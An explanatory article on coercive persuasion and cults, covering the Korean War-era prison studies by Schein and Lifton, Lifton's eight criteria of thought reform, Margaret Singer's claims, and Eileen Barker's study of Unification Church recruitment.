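# Coercive persuasion in cults and high-control groups: the research, the court cases and the warning signs

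## What did the first studies of "brainwashed" prisoners find?

Coercive persuasion is the attempt to change what adults believe and want while physical, social or psychological forces keep them from leaving. The term comes from *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961), a study of Americans who came home from Chinese prisons, some of them grateful to their jailers. During the 1970s, parents and some psychologists in the United States applied the idea to unfamiliar religious groups, and psychologists, sociologists and judges have argued ever since about whether it fits them. The same question now arises about AI systems that people consult on what to believe, want and do.

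People disagree about what to call these groups. J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, writes in *Brainwashing and the Cults* that the parents' organisations of the early 1970s took the word "cult" from evangelical Christian writers, who used it to mean little more than a group with radically different beliefs. His essay appears on the site of CESNUR, the Center for Studies on New Religions, which opposes the claim that such groups brainwash their members. The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA) takes the opposing view. Many sociologists prefer "new religious movement", which carries no accusation but leaves out groups that are old, political or businesses. "High-control group" includes those too, because it means any group, religious or not, that regulates most of its members' information, relationships, time and decisions. Defenders of a particular group can fairly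 object that using this label assumes what the group's critics have yet to show.

*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, is the other founding study. In a preface added in 1989, Lifton acknowledged that the word "cult" had become "somewhat pejorative" but kept using it for groups with three features: a charismatic leader who becomes the object of worship, exploitation of recruits by those above them, and methods similar to Chinese thought reform. His book gives eight criteria for identifying such methods.

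### How the word "brainwashing" arrived

The word "brainwashing" is older than the research. Edward Hunter, an American journalist, coined it from *hsi nao*, literally "wash brain", a colloquialism he quoted from Chinese informants, and in 1951 he published *Brainwashing in Red China*. Hunter believed that the Chinese Communists had discovered a new process that could alter its victims' outlook. Melton points out that Hunter later turned out to have been an undercover CIA agent.

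The official Chinese name was *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, "ideological remolding", which Lifton translated as "thought reform". The programme combined confession of past "evil" with re-education, and the government used it mainly on its own people, in universities, offices, peasant organisations and prisons.

During the Korean War, some American prisoners of war made propaganda broadcasts, some confessed to germ warfare, and twenty-one refused to go home when the two sides exchanged prisoners in 1953. The American military sent psychiatrists and psychologists, including Lifton and Schein, to interview the men who returned. The interviews gave little support to Hunter's theory. Schein and colleagues recall that the camps combined intensive indoctrination with skilful ways of breaking up the prisoners' social structure. The indoctrination changed few minds, but the social control produced a good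 deal of collaboration. A blog post, Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007), quotes Schein as saying that most of the men collaborated at one time or another "by doing things which seemed to them trivial". A prisoner might admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, then share it in a discussion group or on the radio.

Another group of returnees was harder to explain and came closest to fitting Hunter's word. In 1953 China began releasing into Hong Kong students, doctors, businessmen and missionaries whom it had arrested after the war broke out and held for three to five years. Some told the press that they had been American spies, that they had deserved their punishment, and that their captors had treated them leniently. "We had no pressure put on us," one insisted. Schein and colleagues found no evidence that any of them had committed such crimes, and plenty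 of evidence that their treatment had been brutal.

### Forty people in Hong Kong, fifteen in America

Lifton planned a brief stop in Hong Kong in January 1954 but stayed seventeen months. He interviewed 25 Westerners who had gone through thought reform in prison and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had gone through it in universities or "revolutionary colleges". Twelve of the Westerners were Catholic priests, five were Americans, and two were women. Friends, diplomats or fellow missionaries introduced them to Lifton, usually within days of their arrival, and he spent an average of fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner. The Chinese were refugees, and many had lived in Hong Kong for some years. He saw some of them for more than a year and needed an interpreter with eleven.

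Schein's group, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1957 to 1959, interviewed fifteen American civilians about three to five years after their ordeal. The researchers looked for people who had undergone the most intense thought reform in prison and had either given in or successfully resisted. They also used published memoirs, government documents and the observations of people who had been in China but not in prison. They say they did not seek a representative sample, and they ask readers to treat many of their assertions as hypotheses.

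Interviews of this kind are good evidence of what happened to a person and in what order, but poor evidence of how often it happens. Schein chose people because they had experienced an extreme case. Many of Lifton's Chinese subjects had left the mainland because thought reform repelled them, and he could not reach the people it had won over, who were still in China. Two of the Westerners who seemed most thoroughly converted also refused to talk to an American psychiatrist, so he had to study conversion through two others whom he met after they returned to the West.

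Schein could compare people who changed with people who resisted, but neither study included prisoners whom the Chinese had chained and deprived of sleep without trying to re-educate them. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of persuasion from those of imprisonment. The accounts also came from frightened people in transition, and Lifton warned that what they told him depended partly on how they saw him, as an American and a psychiatrist.

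### One prisoner's three and a half years

Lifton divided prison thought reform into twelve psychological steps. Most of them appear in the case of a French physician he calls Dr. Charles Vincent, who had practised in China for twenty years and whose patients included several Communist officials. Five men with revolvers arrested him on a Shanghai street.

Guards put the doctor in a bare cell, eight feet by twelve, with eight Chinese prisoners who were well advanced in their own reform and eager to earn credit towards release by reforming him. They sat him in the middle, shouted that he was an imperialist and a spy, and demanded that he confess. The prison called this a "struggle". Ten hours of interrogation followed. When he still claimed to be innocent, the judge ordered his hands cuffed behind his back and then his ankles chained. He had to eat from a bowl with his mouth. By his account,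 he did not sleep for eight days and nights. In what Lifton calls the assault upon identity, everyone around him told him that he was not really a doctor, that medicine was a cover for spying, and that each protest was a further sign of guilt.

At the same time, his captors worked to establish his guilt. His cellmates told him that the government never arrested an innocent man, so he had himself to blame if the chains hurt. By the second night, Vincent wanted only to get rid of the chains, and he confessed to belonging to an American spy ring that he had invented. The judge pressed for details, found inconsistencies and rejected the confession. On the third night, Vincent instead began to reconstruct every conversation he could remember from twenty years in China.

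After three weeks his captors began demanding information about other people. Vincent listed everyone he had known in the country, with addresses and affiliations, and within another two weeks the lists had become denunciations. Lifton calls this self-betrayal because a man who denounces his friends damages the attachments he would otherwise rely on, and then has only his captors to turn to. The breaking point comes next in Lifton's scheme, but the order can vary in practice. Vincent had already reached his at the end of those first eight days, when he would agree to whatever number of "intelligences" the judge seemed to want.

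About two months after the arrest, the officials suddenly took off Vincent's chains, let him sit down, and spoke kindly to him. They said they regretted his difficulties and would release him soon if he confessed completely. In Lifton's account, this leniency turns a prisoner into "their grateful partner in his own reform". But three times Vincent denied a charge, and each time the officials put him back in chains for two or three days.

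By now he had a compulsion to confess, and the officials taught him how to interpret what he confessed. He had once told an American journalist that the Communist army's artillery was horse-drawn, and from the "people's standpoint" this was military intelligence. He had also told an acquaintance the price of shoes, which was economic intelligence. Because both conversations had taken place, the charge was much harder to deny than an invented spy ring. Lifton calls this step the channelling of guilt, in which a vague sense of having done wrong becomes attached to particular acts.

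Group study then filled ten to sixteen hours of each day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist newspaper or book, each of the others gave an opinion, and the rest criticised it. Prisoners were criticised for small habits too. A man who dropped a plate was accused of wasting the people's money, and one who took up too much room in his sleep was accused of "imperialistic expansion". A prisoner who produced no "wrong thoughts" for a week was accused of resisting. Lifton calls the deeper part of this "logical dishonoring". In his best example, an instructor used the creed of another prisoner, a priest, against him, without needing Communist doctrine. He asked whether the priest believed that man should serve others, and the priest said he did. The instructor then asked who had made his bed at the mission, and the priest answered that his servant had.

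After more than a year the officials reduced Vincent's confession to eight "crimes", each with some link to a real event, and in his third year they shortened it again. By that time he was good at criticising others. He had an hour of outdoor exercise and was teaching medicine to students who came to the prison, privileges that belong to the step Lifton calls progress and harmony. Vincent then signed the final confession in French and Chinese and read it aloud for a sound recording, with film cameras present. A judge sentenced him to three years, which he had already served, and expelled him from China.

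One prisoner told Lifton, "You begin to believe all this, but it is a special kind of belief." He said he accepted it because every time he disagreed, the trouble started again.

### Unfreezing, changing and refreezing

Schein and colleagues reduced the process to three stages because they wanted a model that would apply beyond Chinese prisons. In *unfreezing*, a person loses the supports for his present beliefs. He loses contact with the people who used to confirm his picture of himself, those around him contradict it all day, and guilt and exhaustion weaken it further. In *changing*, he has a reason to adopt new beliefs and looks for a source of them. For the prisoners, this was typically a cellmate further along in reform. In *refreezing*, the new beliefs become stable, but only if something in his surroundings keeps supporting them. Support from one other person whose opinion matters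 to him may be enough.

In their account, the middle stage can work in two ways. Some prisoners identified with a cellmate or official and came to see themselves as that person saw them, and these changes were more or less stable. Others took up the new beliefs as a defence against their own guilt and anxiety, and these changes tended to be temporary.

Schein and colleagues also describe a "ritualization of belief", in which a person repeats the approved view and trains himself not to think anything else, so that he can drop or reverse it when the authorities do. They distinguish this from both conversion and plain lying. Opinions can help a person judge what is true, express his inner conflicts, or get along with others, but under complete control an opinion may come to serve only the last purpose. From what the Americans told them, most of the Chinese cellmates were ritualizing belief in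 this way, though a listener could easily have mistaken it for conviction. Neither research group found a secret technique, and none of this required one.

### How many changed, and for how long?

Almost all of the American civilian prisoners had reportedly made politically damaging confessions, but Schein and colleagues wrote that only "a small percentage" seemed converted when they returned.

Lifton sorted his 25 Westerners by what they said and felt around the time of release. Fifteen were "obviously confused"; they knew that thought reform had affected them and were trying to work out what they now believed. One of them, Vincent, confessed his crimes over dinner in Hong Kong to a wealthy merchant who reminded him of a judge, then denied them all in a letter to his wife the next morning. The other ten were apparent converts or apparent resisters. One apparent convert, a Canadian teacher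 called Jane Darrow in the book, crossed the border determined not to mention that her jailers had chained her. Three months later, back in Canada, she had begun to doubt, and she predicted that she would end up a "left-wing liberal" again.

Three to four years later, Lifton found only one lasting convert among the 25, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, and one or possibly two more among the scores of others he had heard about. He judged that the programme had failed as a way of winning Westerners over to Communism. Its other effects wore off more slowly, and he found people still working through guilt and the loss of their former life in China years afterwards.

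The figure of one in 25 is strong evidence against Hunter's picture of an irresistible method, but weaker evidence of how long such beliefs last while the pressure continues. China expelled these people soon after sentencing them, and they returned to friends and relatives who thought their confessions were nonsense. Schein's model predicts that a new belief will fade in that situation because nothing is left to refreeze it. Neither study could follow a Westerner who had adopted the new beliefs and stayed in China.

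### Did they have to be locked up?

All of the Westerners in both studies had been held prisoner, and the later dispute over cults depends on whether confinement is essential to coercive persuasion. Melton says that Lifton and Schein considered physical "confinement or its equivalent" a necessary condition. He bases this on Schein's statement that "the coercive element in coercive persuasion is paramount", which goes on to describe forcing a person into a situation where he has to expose himself to persuasion to survive "physically and psychologically". If Melton is right, a group whose members can leave is not practising coercive persuasion, and the prison studies have little bearing on it.

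The quotation supports only the claim that coercion is necessary, not that it has to be physical. In their chapter on non-Communist settings, Schein and colleagues write that the model applies whenever a person is "constrained by physical, social, or psychological forces from leaving the influencing situation". They give examples in which nobody is physically confined: someone who wants to leave a religious order after six months, when everyone concerned would call that moral weakness; a patient who stays in therapy for fear of displeasing the therapist; and a churchgoer who sits uncomfortably through a sermon because nobody walks out in the middle of a service. They place coercion on a continuum from ordinary good manners to the Chinese group cell. Nearly four decades later, in *Empowerment, coercive persuasion and organizational learning*, Schein (1999) applied the idea to companies whose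 culture programmes demand that employees rethink themselves. He argued that real learning requires the freedom to leave when it becomes painful.

Lifton's work supports Melton even less. His fifteen Chinese subjects had gone through universities and revolutionary colleges, and he still counted their experience as thought reform. He thought force was more prominent in the prisons and moral appeal more prominent elsewhere, but found it "extremely difficult to determine just where exhortation ends and coercion begins". The same state ran the colleges and the prisons, so the students were arguably never quite free to refuse, although Lifton notes that until about 1952 educated people could still leave China without much difficulty.

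So the texts support the broader reading, which the psychologist Margaret Singer and others later used against new religious movements. But this helps their case less than it might seem to, because the chapter argues by analogy and does not measure whether a convent or a sales pitch changes people as a prison cell does. Schein and colleagues admit to having "taken great liberties" in their assumptions about other institutions. Their definition is also deliberately morally neutral and includes psychotherapy and Alcoholics Anonymous, so meeting it does not show that a group is doing anything wrong. Signs of constraint do not always indicate force either. Thiessen (2006), in ICSA's own *Cultic Studies Review*, observes that new converts may drop old friends by choice.

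Loose vocabulary makes the dispute worse. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, an article on ICSA's site, lists "brainwashing", "thought reform" and "coercive persuasion" as names researchers used for a single topic, although Lifton and Schein chose their terms partly to avoid Hunter's. Schein's term applies only when something keeps the person from leaving, but the constraint need not be physical. He and his colleagues did not say how strong the constraint must be before a belief counts as imposed.

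## What are Lifton's eight criteria of thought reform?

Lifton's criteria describe the setting a person is in, whereas Schein defined coercive persuasion by the forces that keep the person from leaving. By 1961 Americans had accused advertisers, corporate trainers and private schools of brainwashing, and Lifton wanted a standard that anyone could use to judge such claims. He set it out in "Ideological Totalism", chapter 22 of his book. Totalism is his word for an all-or-nothing ideology that claims authority over every part of a person's life. He thought everyone has some potential for it, and that any set of strong convictions can move toward it, especially if it promises a great deal.

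For each criterion, Lifton describes a practice, an absolute assumption that justifies it to the people in charge, and the reactions it produces in everyone else. In his account, these assumptions let the people in charge seek power while sincerely believing they are doing their duty.

### Control, manipulation, purity and confession

*Milieu control* is control over what a person hears, reads, writes and says, and eventually over what he admits to himself. George Orwell imagined a state doing this with a two-way telescreen. The Chinese authorities used other people, which Lifton thought gave them deeper control. In a cell like Dr. Vincent's, the other prisoners kept watch. A prisoner might not know who was telling what to whom, but he knew that the authorities were collecting information about everyone, because they made no secret of it. The authorities assumed that they alone had the truth,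 so they saw it as their duty to create a place that contained nothing else.

A person in such a place can no longer check what he hears, because checking requires both outside information and private reflection. He may come to believe, as his controllers do, that they see the world as God sees it. More often he feels watched by them and resents it, a reaction Lifton calls the "hostility of suffocation". Even if he resents them, ideas from outside may not seem fully legitimate to him until he can share them with somebody else.

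The next criterion is *mystical manipulation*. The leaders provoke particular feelings and behaviour while making them appear to arise on their own, so Lifton also calls it "planned spontaneity". The leaders believe that God or history has chosen them for a higher purpose that overrides ordinary decency. In *Cults* (1987), Lifton applied the criteria to new religious groups and took an example from the Unification Church, founded by Sun Myung Moon. Its "heavenly deception" allowed members to deceive outsiders, whom it saw as living in the realm of evil, for the sake of that purpose. He adds that fundraisers for certain groups denied their affiliation when asked, and that some young people spent time at a group's centres before learning who ran them.

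A recruit who trusts the leaders can accept even painful manipulation as necessary. One of the imprisoned priests, whom Lifton calls Father Luca, said his captors wanted him to trust them like "a child in the arms of its mother". Few people can maintain that trust for long under constant manipulation.

Under the *demand for purity*, the group judges every idea, feeling and act as good or evil by whether it agrees with the ideology. It assumes that people can become perfectly pure, and that anything done to them for that end is moral. In practice nobody expects anyone to succeed, so the effort never stops. A member comes to expect punishment for his impurities and humiliation for failing to get rid of them. He can pretend to feel guilt and shame, but others will probably notice. Jane Darrow, the Canadian teacher, found it safer to feel them. He can also get some relief by denouncing the outside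 world, where the impurity supposedly comes from, and in Lifton's account he hates that world more as his guilt grows.

Churches, courts and therapists all use confession, but a *cult of confession* makes it an end in itself, and people confess to crimes they never committed. The group assumes it owns each member's mind, including his memory and imagination, so it considers keeping anything back immoral. At first, confessing can bring relief, closeness to the other confessors, and sometimes real self-knowledge. With repetition it becomes a performance. Lifton found that it left people with more secrets than before, because they now also had to hide doubts about the movement, and that they gave up small secrets to protect large ones. A young member of a religious group may sincerely confess the sins of his old life while concealing how much he still identifies with it. Confession can also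 make people arrogant. Lifton quotes an Albert Camus character who accuses himself to earn the right to judge others.

### Doctrine, language and the right to exist

A totalist group treats its doctrine as both holy and scientifically proven, so it regards critics as irreverent and "unscientific". Lifton calls this the *sacred science*. It assumes that an absolute science of human beings exists, or nearly does, and that its moral conclusions hold for everyone at all times. In China, the sacred science was Marxism. According to Lifton, the Unification Church invited prominent scholars to large conferences and paid them unusually high fees. The scholars spoke freely, but he thought their presence gave the church the intellectual respectability it wanted. A sacred science comforts people because it simplifies the world and leaves room for both careful argument and sudden insight. But a member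 who is drawn to an idea that contradicts it feels guilty and afraid, and is less likely to pursue the idea.

*Loading the language* means reducing a hard question to a short, final-sounding phrase, which Lifton calls a "thought-terminating cliché". His main example is "bourgeois mentality", which instructors could use to dismiss a Chinese student's wish to express himself, explore another theory, or look for balance in a political judgment. Other terms always expressed praise, such as "progressive", or blame, such as "imperialist". The movement assumes that it owns the language and may change it in any way that helps the cause.

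Lifton granted that every group has some jargon, partly as a badge of membership, but he thought totalist jargon went much further in narrowing what people could think and feel. One of his Chinese subjects, Mr. Hu, said that after using the same pattern of words for so long, "you feel chained". Some people in this position shout the slogans louder to hide their doubts, while others repeat them in public and look for better words in private.

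*Doctrine over person* requires a person to revise any experience that conflicts with the doctrine, which is supposed to be truer than anything that happens to an individual. The group rewrites history to agree with the doctrine, and sometimes rewrites a member's own memories, as in Father Luca's false confession. The prisons cast every Westerner as an "evil imperialist" and devoted much of the programme to making him fit the role. Lifton suspected that the reformers also needed to change prisoners to quiet their own doubts.

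The prisoner's captors demand absolute sincerity and measure it by how far he agrees with them. They attribute any disagreement to a "thought problem" left over from his upbringing. Some people resist by keeping another kind of life in mind. Grace Wu, another of the Chinese subjects, told herself that "the world could not be like this".

The last criterion is the *dispensing of existence*. The group decides who has a right to exist, on the assumption that there is only one valid way to live. Mao Zedong promised democracy to "the people" and dictatorship over "reactionaries", and thought reform offered some reactionaries a way to join the people. Certain political criminals received a death sentence that would be carried out in two years unless they had made genuine progress in their reform by then. One group of European prisoners mocked the distinction between the people and reactionaries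 by pronouncing "people" in two different ways.

In most groups the line is metaphorical, but crossing it can still terrify a member who depends on the group for his sense of existing. Lifton called this criterion perhaps the most significant of the eight. He gave the Peoples Temple, whose leader presided over mass suicide and murder in Guyana in 1978, as an example of a religious group that took the line literally.

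### How the criteria depend on one another

Lifton puts milieu control first because he thinks everything else depends on it. A slogan has less force on someone who can go home and laugh at it with his brother, and it is hard to rewrite a man's past while he is still in touch with people who remember it. The effects can also fade quickly when the control stops, which is evidence for Lifton's view. In a court case he mentions, a member's earlier self began to reappear after the member moved across a table from the rest of the group. This is only one anecdote, but it fits what happened to most of the Westerners in the prison interviews once they were back among friends.

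The demand for purity makes people feel guilty in general, and the leaders learn from confession what each person feels guilty about. They can then use those memories against that person, as Dr. Vincent's captors did when they recast his remark about horse-drawn artillery as military intelligence. They can also forgive the person, which Lifton thought showed their power more clearly than anything else.

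Loaded language keeps a member from pursuing his own doubts. Suppose he notices that a promised improvement has not come. To ask why, he needs a way to say that the doctrine might be wrong. If the only words available are "bourgeois" and "backward", he can explain why someone would ask the question but cannot answer it, so he stops before looking at any evidence. Under the principle of doctrine over person, the fault must then be his own.

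This account of how the criteria fit together is plausible, but Lifton based it on cases in which all eight were present. He had no comparable group who had experienced only some of them, such as the slogans without the confessions, so his interviews cannot show how much each contributes or whether a group could drop one and get the same result.

### The psychology of the pawn

A person who does not trust the system can still serve it, which Lifton explains through what he calls the psychology of the pawn. The person feels unable to escape forces stronger than himself, so he gives all his attention to adapting to them. He becomes sensitive to small cues, learns to anticipate what the authorities will want, and goes along before they have to push him. This spares him a painful conflict, but it also requires him to take part in manipulating and betraying other people.

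The idea explains how such a place can keep running when many of its members have stopped believing. A pawn denounces his neighbour as readily as a convert does, perhaps more skilfully, and the neighbour cannot tell whether he is dealing with a pawn or a convert. In Schein's account, the Chinese cellmates who ritualized belief behaved in much the same way.

Conviction and pawnship can also exist in the same person. Chinese intellectuals openly criticised the Communist Party during the Hundred Flowers episode, then recanted almost at once after the Party's counterattack. Lifton assumed they were very frightened and that much of what they said was ritual, but he thought some also felt real repentance. Outward agreement is therefore weak evidence of belief, which is one good reason to judge the environment, as the eight criteria do, instead of trying to infer what the people in it believe.

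### A standard without a score

Lifton sets no threshold for his criteria. He says only that the more clearly an environment shows the eight themes, the more it resembles totalism, and that the more it uses them to change people, the more it resembles thought reform. He does not say whether all eight must be present, whether some count for more than others, or whether three in an extreme form outweigh eight in a mild one. He also thought that totalism comes and goes. In China it was strongest during reform campaigns and weaker between them, so a visitor's judgment of a group could depend on the timing of the visit.

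Lifton's list is meant to apply to any environment, but the evidence behind it is narrow. All forty of his subjects had been through one country's programme, so their accounts cannot show which of its features are missing from ordinary institutions. Several criteria also require a judgment about what the leaders believe. Observers can easily see that a group bans newspapers, but two of them could easily disagree about whether its leaders think they possess all truth.

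Lifton himself applied the list broadly. He found "most of the characteristics of ideological totalism" in McCarthyism, the American campaign against supposed Communists in the 1950s, though he conceded that it never had the scope or organisation of a thought reform programme. The campaign had a cult of confession and a mythical doctrine, but its targets still lived at home. When Lifton returned to the criteria in *Losing Reality* (2019), he called them the "Eight Deadly Sins". Like a list of sins, the criteria can help people recognise what to look out for, but they don't define how much of it is too much.

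Because the criteria have no score, the result depends heavily on who is judging. By the 1980s Lifton had heard that deprogrammers, who pressed members to give up a group's beliefs, were using the chapter. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, credits the 1961 book with a large part in his own deprogramming in 1976. Lifton had also heard that cult leaders were studying the chapter, apparently to show that their groups were different. The sociologist Thomas Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, points out that gurus compete with licensed therapists, some of whom had found work counselling "cult victims" and their families. This professional interest does not make the therapists wrong, but it is a reason to want a standard that would give both sides the same answer.

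### Monasteries, boot camps and psychoanalysts

Respectable institutions meet several of the criteria. A monastery limits contact with the outside world, requires confession and holds its members to a sacred doctrine. A boot camp isolates recruits and shames them for small faults. A medical residency takes up most of a young doctor's waking hours and teaches jargon the doctor's family cannot follow. Few people would call any of these thought reform. If they are right, showing that a group meets four or five of the criteria does not prove much against it.

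After Lifton described thought reform to a faculty seminar at an American women's college, one professor said that the college was doing the same thing, with older students taking charge of the freshmen so that they would relax, agree with their teachers and become good graduates. A second professor was upset and said that the college did not care what its students believed, but when her colleagues pressed her, she admitted that she did care. A third suggested that teachers should hold their beliefs while recognising that other beliefs are possible, and Lifton thought that this was the real difference between education and totalism.

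Lifton was more critical of his own profession, having trained at the Boston Psychoanalytic Institute with all eight criteria in mind. A single institute treated the trainee as a patient, taught him the theory and decided whether to admit him to the profession. Lifton asked whether this amounted to milieu control, and whether a trainee who had confessed so much to the institute would hesitate to criticise its teaching. He concluded that the training had some totalist tendencies but never came close to thought reform.

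Lifton's general reply to the objection is that the combination and degree of the signs matter. No environment is completely totalist, and many moderate ones show some of the signs. In a related reply, the psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West said that dwelling on the similarities between cults and other groups avoids the crucial differences, as Singer and Addis report in *Cults, Coercion, and Contumely* (1992).

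This reply works for extremes such as Dr. Vincent's cell and a women's college, which are easy to tell apart. It works less well in the middle, where most disputed groups are. One of Lifton's examples is a graduate department run by an authoritarian who accepts only one theory. The students read rival theories mainly to ridicule them, feel guilty if they begin to find one convincing, and depend on this man for their careers. Lifton considers this the closest education comes to totalism, but he distinguishes it from thought reform because the students can eventually choose a different life. He says something similar about strict Jesuit schools, which can benefit a student who later enters the outside world.

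In both examples, the answer depends on whether a person has somewhere else to go, which is not one of the eight criteria. Milieu control overlaps with it, since isolated people find it harder to leave. But a group might meet all eight criteria and still let its members leave, while another could meet only a few and make leaving ruinous. Lifton's reply therefore depends partly on bringing back Schein's question about what keeps people in.

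Lifton's discussion of psychoanalysis shows how hard it is to apply the criteria without a way to measure them. He defends the profession by pointing to its capacity for self-criticism. In 1937 the president of the American Psychoanalytic Association had urged it to stop behaving like a "movement", and others later proposed separating a trainee's therapy from his instruction. This is relevant evidence of openness, but a religious order could also name its own reformers, and Lifton gives no way of deciding how much self-criticism is enough. The eight criteria alone can justify a closer look at a group, but they cannot settle a close case. Psychologists later built questionnaires to measure control inside groups.

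### From Chinese prisons to American cults

In the 1961 chapter, Lifton used the word "cult" loosely, writing that any totalist organisation, even a scientific one, becomes "little more than an exclusive cult". By the 1980s he had narrowed it to the definition in his later preface, which requires a worshipped leader and exploitation from above as well as thought reform. The eight criteria describe only thought reform, so a group could meet all of them and still not be a cult under that definition if it had no worshipped leader and did not exploit its members.

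Lifton thought cults differed from Chinese thought reform in their relation to the society around them. A Chinese student who left a revolutionary college went back to a society that largely supported what he had learned there, while a cult is, in Lifton's phrase, an island of totalism in a mostly hostile society. Its leaders may have to control members more closely than the Chinese did, because every conversation with an outsider threatens to undo the indoctrination. They use physical force less often than group pressure, physical distance (sometimes with no transport out) and a series of increasingly intense and isolated seminars.

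Lifton also suggested that recruits undergo "doubling", forming a second self that exists alongside the first. This would explain why some young people changed back so suddenly once they were away from the group. He did not consider any of the processes "airtight". People left when their doubts became strong enough, and he thought many cults had more trouble keeping members than raising money.

The evidence for this extension is thinner than for the original list. Lifton drew on published cases and on the former members and worried parents who had begun to consult him, and satisfied members had little reason to consult him. Still, people on both sides of the dispute use his vocabulary. Wessinger, a scholar of new religious movements who objects to the "cult" stereotype, suggests that her colleagues speak of "totalistic" groups when they explain deception, coercion and violence to the public.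 She includes prisons, concentration camps and whole nations among these groups.

The full title of Lifton's essay mentions civil liberties as well as totalism, and he did not want his criteria to become a diagnosis or a legal charge. He considered cults mainly a social and cultural problem and warned against treating them as mainly a psychiatric or legal one. He told parents that he opposed coercion both by the group and by deprogrammers who kidnapped its members. He thought therapists could help a confused young person if they worked for that person and not for the parents or the group, and that the law had a place when someone committed fraud or did specific harm to a recruit. He found it much harder to say what anyone should do about a member who acts almost automatically and talks in clichés but says he is happy.

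## Do people who join cults lose the power to choose?

How to respond to a cult member who says he is happy depends partly on whether he could have chosen otherwise. In the late 1970s, several American psychologists and popular writers argued that he could not, because certain groups had found a way to disable recruits' judgment. They concluded that a recruit's decision to join and his happiness afterward were weak evidence of what he wanted.

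Margaret Singer made the most careful version of this argument. Over four years she interviewed nearly 300 current and former members of such groups. She and another psychologist, Jesse Miller, also ran discussion groups for about 100 former members, most of them from large, highly structured organisations such as the Unification Church and the Krishna Consciousness movement. In *Coming Out of the Cults*, a magazine article for *Psychology Today*, Singer (1979) wrote that these groups kept their members loyal through ideology and through practices that, "intentionally or not, amount to conditioning techniques". She argued that the practices narrowed members' attention, restricted their relationships and taught them to distrust reasoning.

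In Singer's account, the process starts when a recruit arrives at the group's house or retreat. He listens to long, repetitive lectures, chants while half awake, meditates, and plays games that hold his attention. Several groups sent members to bed wearing headsets that played sermons. She thought these practices tended to put people into altered states of consciousness and make them suggestible. Meanwhile, members lost touch with their families, and leaders told anyone who objected not to be "negative".

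Singer's main evidence was how people behaved after they left cults. A former graduate student she calls Jack visited his university adviser, who wrote some ideas on the board, handed him the chalk and asked him to outline his own. Jack took this literally and drew a line around the adviser's words. A woman got up in the middle of the night and drove about 65 miles to help a near stranger move stolen goods, because he had sounded authoritative on the telephone. Almost all of Singer's informants said they needed six to eighteen months to get their lives working properly again.

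Singer limited her claim in ways her readers often missed. She blamed the strangest after-effects on conditioning practices acting on "some especially susceptible persons". She also noted that the people whose trance-like lapses lasted longest had generally reported severe depression or other problems from before they joined.

*Snapping* (1978), by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, was much bolder. The title is their word for a sudden change of personality. According to Kirkus Reviews, they thought this change usually followed physical deprivation, stress and an assault of information, and that it altered a person's awareness without damaging the brain. They called the result "information disease". In a passage Melton quotes, they wrote that personal beliefs and self-control "inevitably" give way under this pressure, and that new members soon become "no longer capable of thinking for themselves".

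### Strong influence or no choice at all?

Claims like these have a moderate version and a strong one. The moderate version is that cults influence their members in the same ways as other groups, only more so. The strong version, which Melton calls the "robot theory", is that a cult overpowers a member's free will and keeps him in the group against it. Melton, one of Singer's opponents, argues that her articles could pass for the moderate version, but that she asserted the strong one as an expert witness. Few people on either side deny the moderate version, and even Melton says that much of what Singer published agreed with what other scholars had found in demanding religions.

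In *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, the sociologist Richardson, a sceptic, writes that supporters of the strong version think affection, guilt and other psychological pressures can take the place of imprisonment. Researchers can test the strong version. If a technique overpowers people regardless of who they are, nearly everyone who goes through it should join.

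### Barker's weekends

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the prediction on the Unification Church and published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). "Moonie" is a popular name for Sun Myung Moon's followers, who now consider it derogatory. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that a young member with a good history degree from Cambridge offered her access. He had complained that a sociologist was about to lecture on the church using only the press and a disaffected former member as sources, and she replied that the church gave sociologists little alternative.

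Barker and the church took about two years to agree terms. She insisted on independent funding and a list of the whole British membership, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to both members and outsiders. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists Barker's sample as 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

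Barker first needed a definition of choice that would let her recognise one. She repeats her book's definition in *In God's Name*: a choice involves reflection in the present, memory of the past and imagination of possible futures. A person decides actively when he can foresee at least two options and judges between them using his previous experience and the values and interests he has already formed. The values must already be formed because, if a group could implant new ones over a weekend, a decision based only on those would not be the recruit's own.

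She drew four variables from the definition. The two possible causes were the individual, with everything he brought from his genes to his hopes and fears, and the social environment. The two possible outcomes were joining the church and going back to ordinary life.

Barker used the church's residential weekend workshop as the environment because the church controlled it almost completely. Guests had no contact with the outside world and few chances to talk to one another without a member present, and someone was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a *Spectator* review of the book, Sexton (1984) adds that the hosts smothered guests with affection (one in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose), gave them no time to reflect and withheld important information about the church.

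Barker set out to refute the hypothesis that the workshop environment alone determines whether a guest joins the Unification Church, which would mean that every guest joins. She followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area during 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left within two years, without help from deprogrammers or anyone else outside the church. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. She wrote that the workshop might have been necessary for conversion but was not sufficient. In a footnote, she conceded that it was not even necessary, because she had met a few members who joined after reading the church's scripture on their own.

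Accounts of the book differ on the smaller percentages. Sexton reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were still full-time members two years later. Another summary gives 8% and slightly under 4%. In a third, quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than 25% joined for more than a week and 5% were full-time members one year later. Some of these writers may have counted everyone who applied, and others only those who turned up. In all three accounts, no more than about one guest in twenty stayed for long.

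Membership totals also point to high turnover. Barker (1986) estimates in *Religious Movements* that the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through it during the 1970s. CREST, a British research centre that studies security threats, says high turnover is normal in most such groups.

Barker's recruits who left decided to go while they were still living and working among believers. The prison studies could not provide this kind of evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the group had permanently taken away their ability to decide.

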